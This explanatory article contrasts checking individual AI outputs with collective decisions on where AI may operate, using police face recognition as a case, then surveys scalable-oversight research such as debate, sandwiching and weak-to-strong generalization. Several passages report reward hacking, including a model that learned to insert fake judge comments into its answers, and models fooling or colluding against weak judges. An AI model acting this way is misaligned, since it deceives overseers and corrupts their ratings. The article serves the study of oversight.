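# Oversight of individual AI decisions and collective authority over where AI operates

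## Checking an AI's decisions and deciding where AI may work

People control artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. They check what a system produces and correct its mistakes, or they decide whether a system may do a certain kind of work at all. For example, a judge may read a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend and set it aside, while a legislature may ban such estimates from courtrooms. People often use both kinds of control, but they can succeed at one without achieving the other.

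*Decision oversight* means checking particular outputs or actions of an AI system, in training or in use, and correcting those that are wrong. The core of the idea comes from research on government software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) uses "human oversight" for the judgment a person makes when an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, and separates this from more democratic and institutional ways of governing algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces. Decision oversight is somewhat wider than Green's term because it also includes developers' checks during training and reviews afterward. It includes most of *scalable oversight*, which is work on how people can supervise AI systems whose output they cannot fully judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. In one such method, debate, two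 AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

The second kind of control is over *domains*, which are kinds of task or setting defined by their purpose, such as psychotherapy, criminal sentencing or the choice of military targets. A *domain decision* is a decision on whether AI may enter a domain and, if so, on what terms. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) similarly describe the governance of AI as a matter of "if, how, and by whom" it should be used. Anyone with power over a system can make a domain decision, including the firm that sells it. *Collective authority* is the power to make binding domain decisions, held by a body that answers to more people than the system's developer, buyer or user. For example, under a 2018 ordinance that Green describes, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance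 technology.

Domains have to be defined by purpose because *general-purpose models* can do many kinds of task. Software that looks for tumours on scans is built for one domain, but a chatbot may draft a complaint letter and later counsel a grieving user without any change to the program. A ban on AI psychotherapy must therefore cover the use of AI for therapy, because there may be no separate product to keep off the market. Specialised tools can also be used in other domains. Seger and colleagues point out that people can easily repurpose drug-discovery software to find toxins for chemical weapons.

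### An example: a city that scans faces

The difference between checking an AI's decisions and deciding where AI may work is most visible in face recognition. *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, an essay from the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, divides critics of algorithms into two waves. First-wave researchers showed that many face recognition systems identified minorities poorly, and tried to make the systems more accurate. Second-wave critics asked whether anyone should use the systems at all and, if so, who should govern them.

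Two High Court judges in London, Holgate and Farbey (2026), described how the police version works in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Cameras capture the faces of people in a public place. Software turns each face into a set of numerical values and compares them with the values for people on a police watchlist. If the similarity reaches a pre-set score, the system alerts officers, who compare the two images and decide what to do. Otherwise, the system deletes the data at once.

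Suppose a city's cameras scan 1,000,000 faces a day, each belonging to a different person, and 0.1% of the scans trigger a false alert. Officers review every alert. If they catch 95% of the 1,000 false ones, police wrongly stop 50 people. If they catch them all, police wrongly stop nobody, but the cameras still scan 1,000,000 people a day.

| Number per day | What it counts | The question it answers |
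|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | False alerts | How accurate is the software? |
| 50 | Wrongful stops, with reviewers who catch 95% | How well do software and reviewers work together? |
| 0 | Wrongful stops, with perfect reviewers | What is the most that checking alerts can achieve? |
| 1,000,000 | People scanned | How many people does the city search in order to find a few? |

Decision oversight can reduce the second number to the third. It cannot change the last number, because the scan is over before a reviewer sees anything. Green argues more generally that ideal reviewers would prevent the harms that come from error and bias, but not those of algorithms that expand surveillance or violate human rights. None of this shows that the city should switch its cameras off. The arrests that follow may justify a million scans, and the domain decision is whether they do.

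Real systems raise far fewer false alerts than the invented one. London's Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At that rate, the invented city would have three false alerts a day, and reviewers who catch 95% of them would let through about one wrongful stop a week. The bottom row of the table would not change.

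Error rates also depend on what one divides by. Police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces in a five-month trial that ended in 2026, and nine of the 292 alerts were wrong. That is 0.00065% of scans but 3.08% of alerts (Radar Digital, *Facial recognition in Australia*, 2026). The first figure is relevant to a passer-by who might be wrongly flagged, and the second to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert. Civil Liberties Australia disputed how the police calculated the error rate, but it also complained that they had scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces*, 2026). That second complaint would apply even if the system made no errors. The same is true of the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Writing for the group in *Police Use of Face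 Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) called the technology too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

A low error rate also doesn't show that scanning is worth doing. When the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, the system produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That false alert rate, about 0.0003%, is the same as the one the Metropolitan Police reported. The Metropolitan Police have a better case that their scanning is useful. Their *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* cites more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and support from about 80% of Londoners. Both are reasons to allow police to scan faces, but neither is evidence of how carefully officers review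 an alert.

### Who acts, when, and on what evidence

In decision oversight, the person who acts has an output to examine, such as an officer with two photographs, a judge with a risk score, or a tester at the company that built the model. Decisions about the domains where AI may work belong to whoever controls its use, which may be a police chief, a hospital board, a software firm or a parliament.

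*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes how oversight can come before, during or after an AI's decision. Before a system goes into use, designers set limits on what it can do, and testers attack it to find faults (red-teaming). During use, a person may sit "in the loop" and approve each decision, or "on the loop", watching the system run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Afterwards, auditors read the logs and people appeal decisions that went against them. Some systems, such as fuel injection in a car engine, run too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers have to fix their limits in advance.

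The terms are easy to misread here because Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures before or during use, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. Under their definitions, Green's judge, who weighs a risk score when deciding, would often be exercising control, while a public task force would be exercising oversight.

A domain decision covers every case of a kind, whenever it is made. It usually comes before the first real case, but it can come later, as when a city bans a tool that its police have used for years. A tester who tries difficult photographs on a face recognition system before launch is still doing decision oversight, because the tester is checking whether particular matches are right, not deciding whether the system should launch. The results may well help someone else decide that.

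The two decisions also require different evidence. An officer judging an alert needs to know whether two pictures show the same person. A council judging the practice needs to know what it achieves, what else the money could buy, how people behave when cameras compare them with a watchlist, and who is affected by the mistakes. Some of this evidence appears only across many alerts. The BBC reported that eight out of 10 false alerts in London involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether or not the imbalance is meaningful, an officer reviewing one alert could not have seen it. A council must also weigh values, since people who agree on every figure can disagree about how much privacy is worth.

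A reviewer can dismiss a false alert in seconds, but nobody can undo a wrongful stop or a missile strike. A legislature can in principle vote to reverse a decision about where AI may work. In practice, admitting AI may be harder to undo than keeping it out, because staff lose skills, budgets shrink and software spreads. Seger and colleagues give an extreme case. Meta limited access to the weights of its language model LLaMA (the numbers that make the model work) to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. A week later someone leaked the weights, and anyone could download a copy.

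### Human review rules, licences and trials

Many laws combine the two kinds of control. A *human review rule* is a legal requirement that a person approve, or be able to overturn, an AI system's decision. A lawmaker who writes one makes a domain decision to allow AI, on the condition that there is decision oversight. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. One of these, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to such decisions when the effects on them are significant. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines it precisely.

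A rule of this kind is only as effective as the reviewer. The best-known threat is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. People either miss a problem because the system raised no alarm or follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. In November 2026, UK police inspectors found signs of it in searches that match a stored image against police records. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied on matches too heavily.

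Review can also fail when the reviewer rightly doubts the system's output. In February 2024, a live facial recognition system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother. Holgate and Farbey recount that the officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

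Human review rules are one form of *conditional entry*, a domain decision that admits AI only under set terms, such as a licence, a trial period or human approval. The London police policy that Thompson later challenged in court is a fairly strict example. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), police may scan faces only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as those for major events, or where specific intelligence places a wanted person. Every deployment needs authorisation and an assessment of whether it is proportionate.

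These terms are strict, but the Metropolitan Police wrote them for their own use of face recognition, so they do not amount to collective authority. The court upheld them in April 2026, but the judges stressed that they were ruling only on legality, not on the merits of the technology. Two months earlier, in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), an elected Green member had objected that the force was using face recognition without clear legal authority. Thompson and his co-claimant, by contrast, accepted that the police had the power to use it but argued that the policy left officers too much discretion. The police commissioner took the ruling to mean that the question was no longer "whether" to use the technology.

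Trial periods have the same ambiguity, because a trial can either inform a public choice or let a user start without one. The Western Australian trial had written guidelines and produced figures that a parliament could use. But Burt (2026), in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*, reported complaints from a privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates that the police had rushed the consultation.

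### Limits that companies set for themselves

An AI company that forbids its customers to use a model for choosing military targets has made a domain decision, because it has ruled out a purpose without reviewing any individual output. It has not exercised collective authority, because it is the developer and can change its terms when it likes. The limit may still be wise, and a company can act faster than a legislature and apply its terms in every country where it sells. Seger and colleagues describe a concern that individual firms, under pressure from fierce competition, decide for everyone else which risks are acceptable. In their terms, such choices lack legitimacy, which is acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, even among people who dislike the result.

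A company can give some of that power away. Seger and colleagues suggest that firms hand difficult questions to an assembly of people chosen by lot to represent the affected population, and note that Meta has run pilots of this sort. The arrangement starts to look like collective authority if the company must follow the assembly's decisions rather than treat them as advice.

Checking an AI's decisions raises two questions. The first is whether people, with or without help from other AI systems, can do it well enough to rely on. The second is whether even excellent checking, including whatever scalable oversight research achieves, could settle where AI belongs. Two more questions concern the power to decide where AI may work. One is whether that power should rest with a body that has collective authority or with the developers, buyers and users of AI. The other is whether the limits such bodies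 have already set have lasted.

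## The case for making every AI decision checkable

Developers train many AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that this works well only while the raters can tell good work from bad. In their hypothetical example, a model writes a million lines of complicated code, and people cannot reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly.

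Supporters of decision oversight argue from cases like this that trustworthy checking is what makes AI acceptable anywhere. A legislature can allow AI to plan cancer treatment, but that permission is little use to a hospital that cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. The same is true in any domain where AI does work that people cannot judge unaided. Better checking would help in all these domains, because one general-purpose model may serve them all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) calls effective scalable oversight "a foundational requirement for building trustworthy AI". Someone can accept that oversight is necessary and still think that some domains should stay closed to AI however good the checking is.

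Flaws can also enter a model before it is used in any domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Mistakes in that code can pass into the next model, where they are expensive to repair and may go unnoticed. Banning AI from courtrooms would not prevent or correct these mistakes.

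Poor checking can make a model worse. If a model can earn high ratings by fooling its raters, training will make it better at fooling them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

### From limited time to limited ability

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) treated scalable oversight as a problem of allocating limited human attention. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. A person could judge the cleaning well by inspecting every room, but nobody has time to do that after every training attempt. Developers therefore use a quicker check, such as whether the floor looks clean, and the robot may learn to hide the dirt. Amodei and colleagues suggested using the limited "oversight budget" better, for example by combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones.

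Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably in ways that still work after the models reach broadly human-level performance. The supervision may be labels, reward signals or critiques. Under this definition, extra time may not be enough, since a reviewer with unlimited hours can still lack the knowledge to spot an error. Bowman and colleagues also had in mind models that deliberately mislead their supervisors.

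Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI will likely produce more output than humans can review long before it produces output that experts can't understand. They know of no research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that AI now produces.

### Sandwiching

Methods for supervising systems that outperform people are hard to test, because on most tasks researchers can check the result only if somebody knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues adopted a solution that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021, called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people.

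1. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts use the model to do the task, or train it to do the task reliably. They may try any oversight technique, but they may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the results are good.
4. Experts score the results. If the results are poor, the researchers change the technique and repeat the experiment.

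The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, so that people could eventually use it where no expert is good enough to score the results. As an illustration, Bowman and colleagues asked whether people without medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without help from clinicians or medical literature.

In their own, simpler experiment, people chatted with a model while answering multiple-choice questions, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other set was about stories of about 5,000 words, which people could not read in full within the five-minute limit.

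| Who answered | Exam questions, % correct | Timed story questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the model's help, people closed a little over half of their gap with experts on the exam questions. They also beat the model, so they weren't just copying its answers. But the scores come from only four people per task, answering 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had done far better than the others without help. This was reasonable given the design, but it may have inflated the result. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors of a superhuman system could not.

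The experiment also gives some reason to worry about overconfidence. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted the model's false claims because the claims sounded plausible and they had few ways to check them.

### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed building up human judgment in stages. The basic unit is *reward modelling*, in which a user gives feedback on an AI agent's behaviour and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The agent then learns by trial and error to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. The user only has to recognise good results, not know how to produce them.

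Some results are too complex for the user to judge, so in the recursive version, agents that the user has already trained help to evaluate the next one. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, labels these agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. A₀ learns from human feedback alone. Each agent Aₜ₋₁ then helps people judge the work of its successor, Aₜ, on harder tasks.

Suppose a user wants an agent that designs bridges, but the user cannot assess a bridge design. The user may be able to assess a short load calculation or a cost estimate, and so can train other agents to produce those. When the bridge-designing agent submits a plan, the other agents report on its loads and costs, and the user uses their reports to rate the plan.

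Leike and colleagues said the approach assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They noted that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because someone who cannot work out the answer usually cannot check it either. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to check than to produce.

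Unlike a single round of feedback, recursion makes each new agent's training depend on the earlier agents that help the user evaluate it. If the load-checking agent has learned to overlook a weakness, the user will approve bridges with that weakness and the next agent will learn to build them. Leike and colleagues offered recursive reward modelling as a research direction and warned that its success was not guaranteed.

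### Debate and the argument from complexity theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced a method in which the supervisor gets help from an opponent of the system. Two AI agents see the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. After enough training, the developer can ask an agent for an answer without holding the debate.

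Irving and colleagues illustrated debate between AI agents with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than every consideration that bears on the choice, but if both agents are strong, its outcome is evidence about all the lines they could have taken. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

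To show how much a weak judge might achieve, Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent proposes a solution and H only checks it, the class is NP, which covers problems whose solutions are easy to check.

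An opponent extends the range further. Let q be the question, x Alice's statement and y Bob's reply. Alice can win if she has a statement that H accepts whatever Bob says:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there exists" and "for all". Each further round adds another statement and another possible reply. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding which side wins a board game such as Go if the number of turns is limited.

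One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes between 0 and 15, when there are six. She has to split her total into a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that count in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
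| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After four splits, Alice has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. A range of about a trillion numbers would need only 40 splits. Alice cannot get away with a false total, even though the judge only does some addition and checks one number.

The theorem assumes that the judge applies H without error, but people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues said they did not know whether human judges are good enough. The theorem also assumes that both agents play perfectly, so that Bob always finds the false half, which he may not be able to do in other subjects. Barnes and Christiano identified "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) recount in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play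 Improves Judge Accuracy*. These are long, complicated chains of reasoning for a wrong answer, to which the honest side has no short, simple reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their version of debate to deal with this problem.

A more recent objection is that the debaters themselves may be unable to find the right answers. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), no AI is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as anything in NP), let alone the hardest problems in PSPACE. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A theory of oversight would then have to explain how a model learns the right answers as well as how it proves them to a judge. Irving and colleagues had presented the complexity results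 only as analogies.

Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, could not see the image. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing single pixels. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time after a six-pixel debate. That second figure required the liar to commit to one false digit at the start, and it fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer. Neither debater could fake a pixel, a protection that arguments in words do not have.

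### Debate between language models

In recent experiments, language models argue in words, usually with a weaker model as the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how success changes as the supervised system becomes more capable than its supervisor. The paper measures general ability in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. Success generally fell as the gap grew. From curves fitted to games between models, the paper estimates that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a 400-point gap, compared with 50% for a judge who flipped a coin. The figure is a projection from simplified games, but it suggests that debate may stop helping well before the supervised system is vastly superhuman.

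Two papers from 2026 explain part of the variation. In May, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. They compared this debate format with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. They scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two.

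In the three successful pairings, the main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairings. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all their judges were models.

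In July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues questioned in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* whether the two advisers should be opponents. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In standard debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the collaborative version, the models looked for what caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer.

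| What the weak judge saw | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6 |
| A debate | 49.2 |
| Independent arguments from both advisers | 57.0 |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1 |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two advisers at random. Collaboration beat debate in ten of twelve comparisons, and eight of the twelve differences were statistically significant, all in favour of collaboration. But the judge contributed very little to that success. When the advisers agreed, one judge model accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always following the stronger adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a weak judge may not know which adviser is stronger. The method therefore relies on advisers trying to find the truth, an assumption Jiang and colleagues state. If two dishonest models agreed on a false answer, that judge model would almost certainly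 accept it.

The best recent evidence for debate with human judges comes from an October study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued each side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A change at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if debate made no difference (p = .028). When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

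The study's 507 participants were spread across five experiments. The percentages in the headline result fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. Guessing would have produced 46 right answers, so people finished only modestly above chance. Another experiment tested whether reading one debate helped people with a related question. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly different from chance. Combining people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the largest improvement in accuracy, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

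The AI judges in the same study had mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but not significantly. Irving and colleagues expected people to have time to judge only a few debates, with models trained to predict human verdicts judging the rest. Good results with human judges therefore do not show that this arrangement would work.

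All these experiments used debate to judge answers, but Google DeepMind researchers used it in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge to rate its answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of its answers. Its ratings kept rising while its accuracy fell.

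When a critic earned rewards for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge remained reliable through many more training steps. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic, and it lasted longer. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But they had to limit critics to 150 words, because critics otherwise swayed the judge by writing at length. The researchers believe that debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They have not yet shown that the benefit extends to subjects without a verifiable answer.

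### Weak-to-strong generalization

Sandwiching, recursive reward modelling and debate all try to improve the supervision. In *Weak-to-strong generalization*, Burns and colleagues instead accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and test whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from flawed teaching. A model that can write complicated code may already represent internally whether the code follows the user's instructions. If so, the supervisor only needs to draw out that knowledge. The experiment uses a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

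1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers. Its score is the *weak performance*.
2. The small model labels new examples, including some wrongly, and a large model trains on those labels. The large model's score is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct answers. Its score is the *strong ceiling*.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as:

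PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model taught by it scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the strong model has recovered 10 of the 20 points between its teacher and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

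Burns and colleagues used a model at about the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, to supervise GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Rewarding GPT-4 during training for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The method did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the task closest to how developers supervise models in practice. No technique worked consistently across all the tasks, and the researchers advised against using any of them in deployed systems yet.

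PGR depends on how far apart the models are in capability. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image recognition, PGR fell steadily as the supervisor dropped further behind the strong model. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. If the strong model trains for too long on the supervisor's labels, it starts to learn their errors too. PGR can also make a small improvement look large. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between their version without a critic and training on true answers, but the whole gap was less than five percentage points.

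The comparison with people supervising superhuman AI is imperfect, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Future models may be very good at imitating human judgments, including the mistaken ones, whereas GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned the quirks of a small model. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the test tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks that nobody can do.

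### Whether AI companies use these methods

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI lab using such scalable oversight protocols in production. They make this claim in a single sentence of their review of earlier work and do not describe a systematic search. Companies also keep many details of their training secret, so a lab could be using such a protocol without any public record.

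The labs' recent statements are limited but consistent with the finding. The Google DeepMind paper of August 2026 describes research runs, calls the results "an encouraging early step" and mentions no use of debate in training a released product. Bodkin and colleagues collected public remarks by staff at the other two companies that describe less formal ways of using AI to check AI. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said Anthropic is at a stage of AI adoption that relies on automatic reviews and controls on agents' inputs, with people stepping in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced.

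Asking one model to review another's code resembles the single critique that Elasky and colleagues found useful. But neither remark describes debate or recursive reward modelling, or includes an error rate for the reviews. The evidence for these protocols therefore comes from experiments, mostly on questions with known answers.

### What is settled before the checking starts

Each method begins after someone has chosen a task, set a standard for a right answer and decided that AI will do the work.

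| Method | The task | The standard of a right answer | The decision to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Researchers pick one on which the model falls between ordinary people and experts | The experts' verdict or an answer key | Researchers make it when they pick the task |
| Recursive reward modelling | The user sets it | What the user intends, as learned from feedback | The user makes it before training the first agent |
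| Debate | Someone puts a question to two AI agents | The instructions to the judge and, in most experiments, an answer key | Whoever puts the question to the agents has made it |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Researchers choose a set of examples and a way of scoring them | The correct labels, which also set the ceiling | The researchers assume it, since they want to draw out what the strong model knows |

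In the medical example, sandwiching would test whether people without medical training can get sound advice from a model. Clinicians decide what counts as sound, and the experiment assumes that a model will be giving the advice.

Leike and colleagues considered a single agent serving a single user. They said their method would work with any ethical outlook and any legal or social framework, provided there was enough feedback. They left the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, and how to weigh one user's against another's, out of their paper's scope "despite their obvious importance".

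## The case for deciding first whether AI belongs in a domain

Better checking makes AI more reliable at work it has already been given, but some writers argue that people should first decide whether to give it the work at all, because there may be tasks AI should not do however well it does them. The best-known early version of this argument is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A decade earlier, Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a chatbot best known for imitating a psychotherapist. Some users believed the program was intelligent, which greatly worried him, according to *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024).

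### Weizenbaum on tasks that demand wisdom

In a passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum granted that computers might make correct decisions in some cases if given the work of a judge or a psychiatrist, but always on a basis that no human being should accept. He concluded that the limits on using computers are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts", and that people ought not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise.

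When John McCarthy, a fellow AI researcher, attacked the book, Weizenbaum (1976) explained his reasoning more fully in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on how intelligent a computer could become. But he expected its intelligence to remain alien to some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a person's. A model today, for example, may have been trained on thousands of custody disputes without having been a child or a parent.

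McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses. A surgeon has to treat a body as an object while cutting it, but should never lose sight of the whole person or lead patients to see themselves as objects. Weizenbaum feared that computer therapy would necessarily lead patients to see themselves that way, and that the resulting picture of what it means to be human would damage the wider culture.

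These are separate arguments. One is about how a computer reaches its decisions, and no record of good results could answer it. Evidence could support or weaken the other, which is about what happens to people who depend on computers. For example, researchers could compare how patients of human and machine therapists come to see themselves. Weizenbaum presented this second claim as a belief that others might reject, and in his reply to McCarthy he supported it with the analogy to surgery rather than data about patients.

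Weizenbaum also described systems that nobody should build. Stephen Downes quotes two tests. The first rules out a project if the mere thought of it ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second rules out a project that plainly has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Weizenbaum's example was automatic speech recognition. In his reply to McCarthy, he predicted that governments and other large organisations would use it to listen in on conversations. According to Buchanan's (1976) *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum also objected to replacing people in work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

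Downes understandably finds this part of the argument weaker than the general claim that science needs moral limits. People differ in what disgusts them, and most important inventions have lasting effects that nobody fully foresaw. Speech recognition, now standard on phones, helps people who cannot type. The fear of mass eavesdropping was reasonable, but a limit on eavesdropping would have addressed it without giving up dictation. Defining a domain by its purpose makes such a limit possible.

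### Moor's reply

Three years later, the philosopher James Moor directly challenged Weizenbaum's argument in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that whether a computer is competent at a task should be judged on evidence. An outsider to a culture may lack information, but an informed outsider can still decide well. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it has never had one.

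Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its choices. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Experts disagreed about the right treatment in some cases, so Moor thought people should judge such a program partly by the reasons it gave. He thought the same approach could work for judicial and psychiatric decisions, where the correct answer is often unclear.

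He then considered three general bans and rejected each of them with a counterexample.

| Computers should never make decisions that… | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
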